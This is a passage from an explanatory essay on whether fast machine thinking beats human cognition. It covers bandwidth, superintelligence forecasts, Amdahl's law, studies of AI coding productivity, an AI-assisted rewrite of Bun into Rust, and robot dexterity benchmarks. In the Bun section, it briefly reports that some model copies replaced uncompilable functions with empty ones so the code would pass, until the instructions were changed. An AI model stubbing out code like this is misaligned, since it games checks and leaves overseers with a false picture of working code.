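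Zheng and Meister calculate that a single neuron in the cortex, firing a few times a second, transmits about 10 bits a second, about as much information as the whole person's behaviour. They consider it an open question why behaviour carries so little. Part of the puzzle is that people can pursue only one train of thought at a time, while their senses handle thousands of signals in parallel. If being limited to one train of thought is what holds people back, a machine that could follow many at once would outpace them even with components as slow as neurons.

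The computer scientist Neil Lawrence found a larger difference in communication. Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, divided the computing power of people and machines by the rate at which they can share information:

embodiment factor = computing power ÷ communication bandwidth

A desktop computer of the time did about 10 billion operations a second and could send a billion bits a second, a ratio of 10. For a person, Lawrence used 10¹⁸ operations a second, an estimate of what simulating a brain would take, and about 100 bits a second, rounded up from 60 for talking or reading. That gives a ratio of 10¹⁶. The figure for the brain's computing is very uncertain, but even Carlsmith's lower estimate of 10¹⁵ would make the person's ratio a trillion times the computer's.

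The low ratio lets machines share knowledge much faster than they can write, an advantage that Kurzweil emphasised. A server with a 400-gigabit network link can send a 70-gigabyte model, with everything it has learned, to another server in 1.4 seconds. A person speaking at 60 bits a second would need almost 300 years to convey the same number of bits. Models that cooperate by writing messages to one another benefit much less, because they can send text only as fast as they write it.

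### What many copies add

Running many copies of a model multiplies its output. If each copy writes as fast as GPT-6 Astra, 10,000 copies produce as much text as about 190,000 people talking at once. A company with 10,000 separate questions can use them to get all the answers in the time it takes to get one.

A question is harder to divide among copies of an AI when each step depends on the last. The copies can try different approaches to the same step, but they have to share what they find and avoid undoing one another's work. Bostrom used the term "collective superintelligence" for a large number of lesser minds that together far outperform any existing mind. He expected it to do best at problems that divide easily into parts.

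### Fast minds and better minds

Bostrom distinguished two other ways a machine could surpass people. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. He thought a human-like mind running 10,000 times faster could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and one running a million times faster could do a thousand years of intellectual work in a day. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks vastly better, in the way that people are better than chimpanzees at planning or language.

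Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, had drawn a similar distinction in a 1993 essay that popularized the idea of a technological "singularity". He imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's life would produce any human insight. Vinge did expect superhuman machines within thirty years, but he argued that a fast human-like mind would be a weak form of superhuman intelligence, and that a stronger form would differ from people as people differ from dogs.

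Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, used the dog to make a more sceptical argument in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). A dog that thinks faster, he wrote, is still unlikely to play chess, and human intelligence takes years of experience and training that a higher clock speed may not replace. Walsh still expected machines to reach superhuman intelligence in 30 or 40 years. He doubted only that they would then improve themselves at an exponential rate, as Good's intelligence explosion requires.

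The dog argument works against anyone who infers intelligence from speed alone. It is much weaker against Good's and Bostrom's versions of the forecast, because both assume a machine that already thinks about as well as a person. Walsh's point about experience has also weakened. Adding chips shortens training as well as thinking, and developers now train models in months on more words than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes.

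Walsh also argued that returns may diminish. Suppose a machine starts with an intelligence of 1 and improves itself by a half, then by a quarter, then by an eighth:

1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 2

In Walsh's example, a machine can improve itself forever without passing 2, because each gain is half the last. Faster hardware would bring it close to 2 sooner but would not raise the limit. Walsh offered no measurement to show that gains would halve in this way. If each gain were as large as the last, the total would grow without limit.

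He also thought intelligence itself might have limits. His example was Dunbar's number, a supposed limit of 100 to 250 stable relationships per person, which researchers inferred from the sizes of primates' brains and social groups. He accepted that there is no reason to think people are near the highest possible intelligence.

Walsh made a more exact argument from computational complexity, the study of how fast the work grows as a problem gets larger. In some problems, each added item doubles the number of possibilities. Someone choosing which of 30 parcels to load into a van has about a billion combinations to try, and one more parcel makes it two billion. A computer a million times faster can handle only 20 more parcels in the same time, because doubling 20 times multiplies the work by about a million. Walsh added that some problems, called undecidable, can't be solved by any general method,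 however fast the computer.

Exhaustive search is rarely necessary, though. People load vans well enough with rules of thumb, and Walsh acknowledged that much of AI consists of finding such rules. The same mathematics limits what any mind can do, including a human one, but it gives no reason to think that people are close to that limit or that machines cannot surpass them.

His remaining objection was that skill at a task differs from skill at improving oneself. Speech recognition programs had become much better by 2016, but they had done nothing to improve deep learning, the method behind them. The evidence on whether AI systems can now speed up AI research did not exist when he wrote.

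### What extra time buys

Speed can improve the quality of thinking when a machine uses the time it saves to try more possibilities, check them or practise. The simplest case is repeated guessing. If a model has a probability q of solving a problem in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With a 1% chance per attempt, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance of success and a thousand give more than 99.99%. If the chance per attempt is zero, as it is for Vinge's dog, a million attempts still give zero. The formula assumes that something can pick out the right answer. A computer can test whether a program runs or a chess move wins, but it can't test whether a business plan is wise in the same way. The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but attempts by the same model are not, since a model that misinterprets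 a question once will often do so again.

Search can add a lot when the rules are exact, as they are in the game of Go. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero, which David Silver and colleagues described in 2017, combined a neural network that suggested moves with a search that explored what might follow them. The network alone rated 3,055 on the Elo scale, which ranks players by their results against one another. With search, the program reached 5,185. A player with a 400-point lead wins about ten times as often as it loses, so the full program would almost never lose to the network alone.

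The network's own skill came from fast practice. AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games against itself in 40 days, which would take a person playing ten games a day about 8,000 years. It could play that many because a computer can play Go as fast as its chips allow. Practice like a trainee surgeon's is much harder to speed up, because patients do not heal any faster when the surgeon thinks faster.

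Language models show the same effect over a wider range of subjects. Artificial Analysis combines the results of several tests into an Intelligence Index and runs many models at different reasoning settings, which control how much they write before answering:

| Model | Low | Medium | High | Extra high | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 43 | 52 | 55 | 55 | 57 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35 | 48 | 52 | 57 | 59 |
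| GPT-6.1 Sol | 35 | 46 | 50 | 52 | 55 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 19 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 36 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 10 | 18 | 21 | 23 | 28 |

More reasoning raised every model's score, but each increase usually added less. GPT-6 Astra gained nine points when its time before answering rose from 2.6 seconds to 8 seconds, and only five more from the next 340 seconds. Extra reasoning at the top of the range can be useless. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 50 at its extra-high setting and 49 at its maximum.

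The table also gives a rough test of whether extra time can make up for a weaker model. Extra time can close a moderate gap in quality, but large gaps remain even after minutes of reasoning. GPT-6 Luna at its maximum setting took 136 seconds to start answering and scored 28, well below the 43 that GPT-6 Astra scored after 2.6 seconds. Claude Haiku 5.5 at its maximum setting just passed Claude Opus 5.5 at its lowest, 36 to 35. GPT-6.1 Sol at its maximum setting matched GPT-6 Astra at its high setting, for $1.27 a task instead of $3.24.

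This kind of index cannot show how far the trend goes, because its points do not measure equal steps in ability and the hardest questions may need knowledge that reasoning cannot supply. But the results do show that speed has some effect on quality. Faster hardware would let GPT-6 Astra finish its 348 seconds of reasoning sooner, so users would get its score of 57 in the time they now wait for a score of 43.

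### How slow steps limit a fast project

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job helps only as far as that part took up time in the first place. Suppose a job takes one unit of time and a share p of it becomes s times faster. That share now takes p/s, while the rest still takes 1 − p, so the new total is (1 − p) + p/s. Dividing the old time by the new one gives the speed-up of the whole job:

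speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If 80% of a project is thinking and thinking becomes a million times faster, the project runs about five times faster, because the other 20% takes as long as before. The table compares this with a 25-fold speed-up in thinking, which is about how much faster the leading language models already produce text than a typist.

| Share of the project that is thinking | Thinking 25 times faster | Thinking a million times faster |
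|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 4.3 times | 5 times |
| 99% | 20 times | 100 times |
| 99.9% | 24 times | 999 times |

When thinking makes up 80% of the work, thinking a million times faster instead of 25 times faster saves very little extra time. The additional speed makes a big difference only in projects that consist almost entirely of thinking. A drug trial that has to follow patients for two years takes at least two years, no matter how quickly anyone designs it.

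Amdahl's law assumes a fixed division between the work that speeds up and the work that doesn't, but people often change that division. The computer scientist John Gustafson observed in 1988 that users with faster machines tend to take on larger problems, so the share of the work that benefits from speed grows. A fast thinker could also plan fewer and better experiments, replace some with simulations, or run them side by side. The share of time spent waiting would then shrink, by an amount that depends on the field. Car designers already use computer models in place of many crash tests, but nobody can yet simulate a patient well enough to replace a clinical trial.

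### What happens when developers use AI

Software development is a favourable case for fast thinking because almost all of the work takes place on computers. It also leaves records. A developer writes lines of code, bundles related changes into a "commit", and submits a "pull request", which asks colleagues to review the changes and merge them into the shared program. Eventually the team packages the program as a release that people can install.

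In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, and compared what each did next. After adopting three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, developers wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code as before, made 2.8 times as many commits and opened 2.5 times as many pull requests. But they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published only 1.3 times as many releases.

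The gains shrink at each stage because people still have to review the changes and decide what to publish. By Amdahl's law, if speeding up one part 17.3-fold makes the whole 1.3 times faster, that part took about a quarter of the original time. This is only an analogy, since releases differ in size and nobody timed the stages, but it fits the fact that developers spend a minority of their time writing code.

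Demirer and colleagues used a related model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. The results depend on how easily one can replace the other, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. They estimated it at 0.25, which is low. In a simplified version with equal weights, where A is the output of the AI-assisted stage, H is the human effort and both start at 1, the formula is

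output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling A raises the output by 21%. Making A infinite raises it by only 26%, because the human effort has not changed. Any further gain has to come from better or faster review, or from removing the need for review.

The number of new apps rose in the Apple, Google and Chrome stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four marketplaces the study covered. The new apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them, and the data do not separate these explanations. The data also leave out most of the software that companies write for their own use.

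*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software firm that put no limit on the use of AI tools. In June 2025, its chief technology officer announced that the firm would double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. For the 564 developers who had been active for at least three months, the monthly average rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline.

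Not all of that increase came from AI. When He and colleagues compared each developer only with coworkers in the same month, the tools accounted for a 1.46-fold gain. The gain was about 12% when developers first adopted the tools and grew as they used them more. Its exact size is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. The added work looked real, as the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. He and colleagues treated the firm as an upper bound for the industry because conditions there were so favourable.

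The firm's pull requests increased by a factor of 3.1 but its pool of reviewers only by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also approved changes without comment more often than before.

Taking part of the slow step away from people, as the firm did, is one way around the limit set by Amdahl's law. So far it has done no obvious harm to the code. Developers did not reverse merged changes more often than before, and they did not open unusually many bug fixes after changes written by AI. But both measures can miss faults that take months to appear. Adoption raised output by 44% in repositories (collections of code) created since 2022, but the 12% increase in older ones was too small to distinguish from chance.

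### A year of work in eleven days

A much larger speed-up is possible when machines can do the checking. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used tool for running and building JavaScript programs. He wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and memory mistakes caused many of its crashes. The compiler for the Rust language rejects most code with such mistakes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimated that translating Bun's 535,496 lines would take a small team a year. Using an unreleased version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, he finished in 11 days, about 33 times faster.

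He and Claude first spent three hours discussing and settling how to express each Zig pattern in Rust. He then tried the procedure on three files before starting on all 1,448. Up to 64 copies of the model worked at once. For each file, one copy wrote the translation, two others looked for errors, and a fourth corrected them. The reviewing copies saw only the changes, not the first copy's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

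At their peak, the copies together wrote 1,300 lines a minute, or about 20 each. If a line of code takes ten tokens, each copy wrote only three or four tokens a second, far below the speed at which leading models generate text. Much of the capacity went on reading, reasoning and reviewing. The project's speed therefore came largely from running so many copies at once.

Writing the code also took up only a small part of the 11 days. The finished change added more than a million lines, which would take about 13 hours to write at the peak rate. None of that code worked at first, and most of the time went to fixing about 16,000 compiler errors and hundreds of failing test files. Copies of the model interfered with one another's files early on, and some replaced functions that would not compile with empty ones. Sumner dealt with these problems by changing the instructions. Slow disks also held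 up the work for minutes at a time because Sumner had forgotten to pay for faster ones.

The project suited machines unusually well. The old program already defined what the new one should do, and different copies of the AI could work on different files. Most importantly, Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, so the same tests could check the Rust version. The programmer Simon Willison called this a "crucial enabling factor" (Willison 2026). The tests contained about a million separate checks, which a computer could run without human judgment. A team deciding what a new product should do has no comparable way to check its work.

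The one-year estimate is Sumner's own, and he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and sells the model he used. But the translation is in use. Sumner reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had run on it since 17 June. In July, Willison (2026) found in his own copy of Claude Code the number of a Bun version that had not yet been released publicly, which supports the claim.

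The new version also took time to reach everyone else. On 14 May, the translation passed its tests on every supported system. More than nine weeks later, on 19 July, the latest standard release of Bun was still the old version, and the Rust version was available only as a test build.

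## Why handling objects is hard for machines, and what robots can do now

Robots can now outrun people, but they handle everyday objects slowly and often fail. Figure, a California company that makes humanoid robots, tested its robots in 30 unfamiliar homes, where they completed 56% of their chores. The premise that robotics will let machines handle natural objects therefore has much weaker support so far than the premise about fast circuits. Fast circuits help robots practise in simulation and keep their balance, but they help less once a robot touches something, because they don't change how fast real objects slip, fold and fall.

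### Moravec's paradox

Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could fairly easily match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, but engineers struggled to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. His observation that perception and movement are harder for machines than formal reasoning, though easier for people, became known as Moravec's paradox.

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals that saw or moved badly left fewer descendants, and after a billion years of this selection, by his estimate, large parts of the human brain are extremely good at seeing and moving. Abstract thought is perhaps 100,000 years old, and he believed that people are not yet very good at it. People don't notice how much work it takes to see and grasp a cup, because the brain does that work unconsciously. Anyone who judges a task by how hard it feels will therefore misjudge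 how hard it is for a machine. Karol Hausman, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, told Understanding AI (2026) that he makes this mistake himself. Acrobatics look impressive because people find them difficult, but picking up a can of Coke can be very hard for a robot.

Machines have mastered some skills that evolved long ago. Neural networks became good at recognising objects in the 2010s, once developers had enough labelled pictures and computing power. Running is another such skill. Understanding AI reports that a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds at the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, while the fastest robot a year earlier took more than 20. *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (Fung, 2026) gives a time of 8.64 seconds for the robot Tiangong Ultra. Either time beats Usain Bolt's human record of 9.58 seconds.

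Robots run much better than they do laundry partly because of the age of each skill and partly because of what they have to touch. A running track is firm, level and still. The robotics entrepreneur Brian Machado told Understanding AI that "the floor doesn't do anything". A shirt, however, changes shape whenever a robot touches it.

### Picking up a glass, step by step

Unloading a dishwasher involves many small acts, such as picking up a glass. A robot has to find the glass, plan how to grip it, reach for it, make contact, adjust its grip and recover if something goes wrong.

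Transparent objects are hard to find because a depth camera often measures the distance to whatever is behind them. The robot's hand also blocks the head camera's view just as the fingers close. Figure added cameras to the palms of its Figure 03 robot to deal with this. Planning how to handle a glass means deciding which side to grip, what to move out of the way and where to put the glass down. Language models have made this planning easier because their training text contains a lot about kitchens.

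Engineers solved much of the problem of reaching decades ago. An industrial arm on a fixed base can return to the same point to within a fraction of a millimetre. A humanoid also has to keep its balance, because stretching out an arm shifts its weight. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review of what robots can do without human control, points out that a robot can be 10 centimetres off course when crossing a room, but not when grasping a glass.

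Most of the trouble starts at contact. While the hand is moving through air, an error of a millimetre makes no difference. When a hard finger meets hard glass, the same error produces a force:

force = stiffness × distance pressed in

If a robot's finger and a glass together have a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, a finger that goes one millimetre too far presses with 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water. Softer fingertips reduce this force but make the glass's position in the hand less certain.

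The robot also has to press hard enough for friction to hold the glass up. With one finger on each side, each finger needs at least this much force:

grip force = weight ÷ (2 × coefficient of friction)

The coefficient of friction measures how well two surfaces grip each other. A 300-gram glass weighs about 3 newtons. If the coefficient is 0.5, two fingers holding the glass must each press with 3 newtons. If the glass is wet and the coefficient drops to 0.2, each finger needs 7.5 newtons. A camera cannot measure friction, so the robot has to guess or feel the glass begin to slip.

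A glass that slips from the hand falls 5 centimetres in a tenth of a second. People usually tighten their grip sooner than that, without thinking. Electronics could react faster still, but only if sensors in the fingers detect the slip, and many robot hands have no sense of touch. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* claims that the fingertip sensors on its newest robot detect a force equal to the weight of three grams.

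Soft objects add another difficulty. Six numbers give a glass's position and orientation, three for each, but describing a crumpled shirt takes the positions of thousands of points, many of them hidden in the folds. The shirt also has no single correct place to grip, and Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* notes that a slight slip of one finger can make the cloth bunch up or fall.

Even rare mistakes add up over a long task. If each action succeeds with probability p, and any failure spoils the task, the probability of completing n actions is

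pⁿ

One of Figure's kitchen demonstrations consists of 61 actions. A robot that gets each action right 95% of the time would finish such a task only 4% of the time. At 99% per action it would finish 54% of the time, and at 99.9% it would finish 94% of the time. A robot that gets 99% of actions right would also finish 94% of the time if it noticed and repaired nine out of ten mistakes. Some mistakes, such as dropping a glass, can't be repaired.

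### How robots learn

Most factory robots repeat movements that an engineer programmed, rather than learning them. An arm can weld the same joint thousands of times because the assembly line delivers each car frame to the same spot. Robots that have to cope with variety mostly use neural networks, and the leading approach is the vision-language-action model. Developers start with a general-purpose model that takes in images and text and produces text, the newsletter ChinaTalk explains. They then train it on examples from robots until it produces instructions for movement instead, such as joint angles or gripper commands.

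Most of these examples come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely while a computer records the camera images and the movements. The model learns to predict what the operator did next. Understanding AI reports that Physical Intelligence trained a robot to turn a sock inside out with 176 successful demonstrations, or about eight hours of data. Figure's *Helix Accelerating Real-World Logistics* claims that eight hours of carefully chosen demonstrations were enough to teach a robot to sort parcels, and that the robot then worked faster than the people who demonstrated the task.

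Imitation has a weakness that Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed in 2010. A small mistake puts the robot in a position that no operator demonstrated, where it is more likely to make another. Suppose the model has a small probability ε of going wrong at each step, and a mistake can throw it off for the rest of the task. In a task of T steps, the expected number of bad steps can then reach about

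½ε × T²

A task twice as long can contain four times as many bad steps. Developers reduce these errors by recording how operators correct mistakes, or by letting the robot learn from its own attempts.

Teleoperation is also slow, since an hour of work gives at most an hour of data. Some developers collect data without a robot by giving people hand-held grippers to use at home. *RDT2*, a paper on a general-purpose robot model, describes more than 10,000 hours of demonstrations from such a device. The Chinese company Maniformer told ChinaTalk that it had collected more than a million hours of data since February 2026, and that it pays about $12 for each usable hour. It rejects much of what people submit, sometimes because they did a chore too quickly.

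Video of people doing chores is far more plentiful. Figure collects it through a phone app and wearable cameras for its Index dataset. *Introducing Index* counts 373 different tasks and 1,146 objects in every 1,000 hours. Such video does not record how hard a person squeezed, and a human hand moves differently from a robot's. Figure's *Project Go-Big* reports that robots learned to navigate cluttered rooms from human video alone, but that task does not involve gripping objects.

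Reinforcement learning trains a robot without demonstrations. A program tries out actions, gets a score for the result, and adjusts the network so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Developers usually do this in simulation, where a robot can fall repeatedly without breaking. They randomly vary friction, weights and delays between simulations, so that the real values are likely to fall within the range the robot has practised.

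Fast circuits help most with training in simulation. Figure trained one of its networks in more than 200,000 simulated environments at once. Even if each simulation runs only as fast as real time, together they provide a year of practice in under three minutes. This gives the network the same advantage that AlphaGo Zero got from playing millions of games against itself, provided that the simulation is accurate.

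Simulations of walking are accurate enough to be useful because engineers know the robot's body well and the ground is simple. Contact between fingers and soft or slippery objects is much harder to simulate. *Genie Sim 3.0* (2026) claims that simulated data can replace real data, but only "under controlled conditions". The robotics company Genesis AI is more cautious. Its paper *The Role of Simulation in Scalable Robotics* explains that the company uses its simulator to test models but keeps simulated data out of their initial training. Otherwise, a model might score better only because it had adapted to the simulator's quirks.

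Kurzweil emphasised the advantage of machines sharing what they have learned, but robots can do this only partly. Two identical robots can run the same network, but a robot with different hands, joints and sensors cannot simply repeat another robot's movements. In Fung's example, a fixed laundry machine that has learned to fold a shirt could pass on to a humanoid how to recognise a trapped sleeve, but the humanoid would still have to work out how to free the sleeve with its own fingers without losing its balance.

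### Layered control in Helix 02

A robot has to react to a slip within milliseconds but can take seconds to decide which cupboard a bowl belongs in. One large model can't do both because it is too slow to catch a slip. GPT-6 Astra takes 2.6 seconds to start an answer even at its lowest reasoning setting, and a glass that falls from a kitchen counter hits the floor in less than half a second.

Figure's answer is to give each timescale its own network. The first version of its control system, which it describes in Figure's *Helix*, combined a slow planner with a fast network for the upper body. Helix 02, which followed in 2026, controls the whole body with three networks:

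| Network | Task | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| System 2 | interprets the scene and instructions, and chooses the next goal | slow (no fixed rate given) |
| System 1 | turns camera images, touch and joint positions into target positions for every joint | 200 times a second |
| System 0 | keeps the robot balanced and moves the joints towards those targets | 1,000 times a second |

To unload a dishwasher, System 2 might set the goal of carrying the bowls to the counter. System 1 sets target positions for the arms, fingers and legs, and updates them every five milliseconds. A glass that has just been dropped falls about a tenth of a millimetre in that time. System 0 adjusts the motors every millisecond to keep the robot balanced as it lifts the bowls. Figure trained System 0 in simulation and on more than 1,000 hours of recorded human movement, and says System 0 replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written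 code.

System 0 has 10 million parameters. At two operations per parameter, running it 1,000 times a second takes 20 billion operations a second, a tiny fraction of what one H100 can do. Computing speed therefore no longer limits a robot's balance. Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy* describes a two-minute task as "thousands of consecutive correct decisions". Most of those decisions do not have to be exactly right, because the next correction follows within milliseconds.

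Faster chips cannot speed up a robot's body as they speed up its computation. Moving an arm the same distance in half the time takes four times the force, and moving it in a tenth of the time takes a hundred times the force. A robot that thought a million times faster than a person would still have to wait for a sheet to settle on a bed or a pan to heat up. But robots have not come close to these physical limits. Rivière and Denain found that robots typically take three to ten times as long as people, who face the same physics.

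In its main demonstration of Helix 02, Figure showed a robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher in four minutes without help. It closed a drawer with its hip and lifted the dishwasher door with its foot when its hands were full. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* points out that Figure did not give an error rate or say how many attempts it had filmed. The dishes were plastic, and nobody outside the company could tell how the robot would manage in a different kitchen.

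### Chores in 30 unfamiliar homes

Figure's next system, Helix 2.5, addressed some of these gaps. In September 2026 the company published results from 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area where it had collected no data. The robots had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. Figure fixed the rules in advance, and Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) lists them. In the living room, a robot had to put 13 to 15 toys in a basket, taking no more than a minute per toy. It had three minutes to fold each towel so that the four corners were within an inch of each other. Partial success counted as failure, and so did any attempt in which a person stepped in for safety.

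The test also compared two versions of the network. Figure trained both on the same examples of the three chores, but only one had first learned from the human video in Index. The graders did not know which version they were watching. With Index, the robots completed 237 of 420 attempts (56%), according to Леви's column *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Without Index, they completed 9% according to Figure, or 8.3% according to the column.

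Figure calls this "zero-shot" performance, a term that can mislead. A Chinese report, 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, says the robots had already trained on these three chores elsewhere. The homes, toys and bedding were new to them. The test shows that a robot can do a chore in an unfamiliar house after learning it elsewhere, but not that it can work out a new chore for itself.

A rise from 9% to 56% may also exaggerate the improvement in each movement, because mistakes add up over a task. If tidying 14 toys succeeded as often as the average chore, and the robot had the same chance with every toy, its success rate per toy would have risen from 84% to 96%. Tidying all 14 toys 95% of the time would require a success rate of 99.6% per toy, or about one failure in 270 toys instead of one in 25.

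All of these results come from Figure, and Gulf News notes that no independent experts have reviewed them. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that Figure says it has not solved general humanoid robotics. Still, fixed rules, a fair comparison and hundreds of attempts make the results much better evidence than an edited video.

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain collected results for other tasks, mostly from the companies that made the robots. The table adds Helix 2.5 for comparison.

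| Task | Success rate | Speed compared with a person |
|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | over 99% | close to human |
| Folding napkins for 24 hours (Dyna Robotics) | 99.4% | 60% as fast |
| Sorting parcels for an hour (Figure) | about 95% | a quarter as fast |
| Folding T-shirts and shorts (Physical Intelligence) | 95% | about a fifth as fast |
| Folding harder items such as jeans (Physical Intelligence) | 75% | a tenth as fast or less |
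| Whole chores in unfamiliar homes (Helix 2.5) | 56% | not given |

Robots do best at simple work in surroundings that stay the same. They do worse as objects become more varied or tasks get longer. Rivière and Denain think the main obstacle is transfer, the ability to cope with new objects and places without retraining. Companies rarely demonstrate this ability. Understanding AI describes a robot in a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse that took about 40 seconds to fetch each box, and its maker had to retrain it for every new product.

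Robots are learning new skills quickly, though. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a list of 15 tasks for humanoids, most of them trivial for an eight-year-old, such as opening a door or making a peanut butter sandwich. Three and a half months later, Physical Intelligence had demonstrated ten of them. Its robot, trained on each task, succeeded 52% of the time and usually took four to ten times as long as a person. Holson then set harder tasks, including making a bed, hammering a nail and catching an egg. More than seven months later, Understanding AI knew of no team that had announced a solution to any of them. Figure's test in September did include making beds, but under Figure's own rules.

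### Language models at the controls

General-purpose language models now also compete with specialised robot models. Anthropic tested its own models on several robot bodies and reported in July 2026 that they could not control a humanoid without a separate network trained to handle its movements. But the combined score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview, which is about a year newer.

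In November 2026 Artificial Analysis published a test in which language models control a simulated Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid robot. Each model writes code to direct the robot, and a separate program keeps it balanced. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that the nine models got five practice runs at each of ten household and industrial tasks before working in rooms they had not seen. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71.0 points out of 100, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 57.5. The score includes partial credit, and Astra fully completed 61 of its 100 attempts.

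All nine models got full marks for walking through a warehouse, and Astra also played a toy piano perfectly. But no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed only five dishes in the rack. Whenever a model put a box on a shelf, the robot had pressed the box between its palms instead of gripping it with its fingers. In a separate trial, seven of the nine models broke a dish at least once, even though the instructions included a warning that it was fragile.

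A second test from the same month, Robots' Last Exam, separates planning from control of a body. It consists of 16 complete jobs, such as preparing a drink in a simulated café. Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot*, a Vietnamese news report, gives results for two versions. When the models controlled floating grippers that could move anywhere, Claude Fable 5.2 completed five of the 16 jobs. When they had to use the arms and joints of a simulated robot, none of the nine models completed any. Fable 5.2 also completed 46 of 80 short tasks tested separately, so it failed mostly when it had to combine such tasks into a whole job using a realistic body.

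Results depend heavily on which tasks a test includes. RoboDojo, a widely used test from several universities, has a simulated section with 42 tasks for robot arms. GPT-6 Astra briefly led it in the autumn of 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached a success rate of 64.9% in November. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* looked at Astra's results task by task. Astra did very well where the robot needed knowledge, for example to arrange number tiles into the largest possible number, but badly at precise work such as putting tubes into a rack, where specialised models were better. It would have lost first place if the test had included a few more precision tasks.

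Scores differ even more between other tests. According to Bug.hr's *Humanoidni roboti ne uspijevaju dovršiti skoro 90 posto kućanskih zadataka*, Stanford University's AI Index gives the best systems almost 90% on RLBench, a simulated set of short tasks, but 12.4% on the more realistic household tasks of BEHAVIOR-1K. Companies can also choose favourable test conditions. The Korean company RLWRLD claims a success rate of 86.8% for its model, against roughly 40% for two rivals, but R&D World notes that the tests used the same type of robot on which RLWRLD had trained the model.

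Real robots driven by language models spend much of their time waiting for the next instruction. The testing group Robocurve had Astra stand three bottles upright with a pair of robot arms. With the original control software, Astra succeeded in five of ten attempts and took a median of 16.6 minutes. Robocurve then added tools that let Astra adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once. The same model succeeded in all ten attempts, the median time fell to 4 minutes, and the average computing cost fell from $164 to $13, according to Laurente-Ticong.

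Four minutes is still very slow for a job that takes a person a few seconds. But the result shows that some of today's slowness comes from how developers connect models to robots, which they can fix without a better model or faster chips. Ten attempts are too few to show precisely how much reliability improved. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* recommends a standard method for calculating the range of success rates that fit a result. For ten successes out of ten, the range is 69% to 100%, and for five out of ten, it is 19% to 81%.

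### The dispute over touch and data

Roboticists disagree about whether more data and bigger models will be enough to give robots human dexterity. Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that companies are collecting the wrong data. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and video doesn't record what they sense. Brooks described an experiment by the neuroscientist Roland Johansson in which a person needed about four times as long to take a match from a box and light it when their fingertips were numb.

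Brooks also argued that neural networks succeeded with speech and images partly because engineers had spent decades finding good ways to record sound and pictures. Nobody has done the same for touch. If he is right, even a huge amount of video will leave out much of what a robot needs to learn.

The match experiment also gives some support to the view that robots can manage without much sense of touch, because the person with numb fingertips still lit the match. Surgeons worked for years with robotic instruments that gave them almost no sense of touch, and learned to judge forces from how the tissue moved. Physical Intelligence's robot turned a key in a lock without force sensors. These cases show that vision can replace much of what touch provides, though more slowly. But the surgeons and the person with the match had used their sense of touch all their lives, and no robot has had that training.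 Figure combines the two approaches, since its robots have touch sensors but its largest dataset consists of video.

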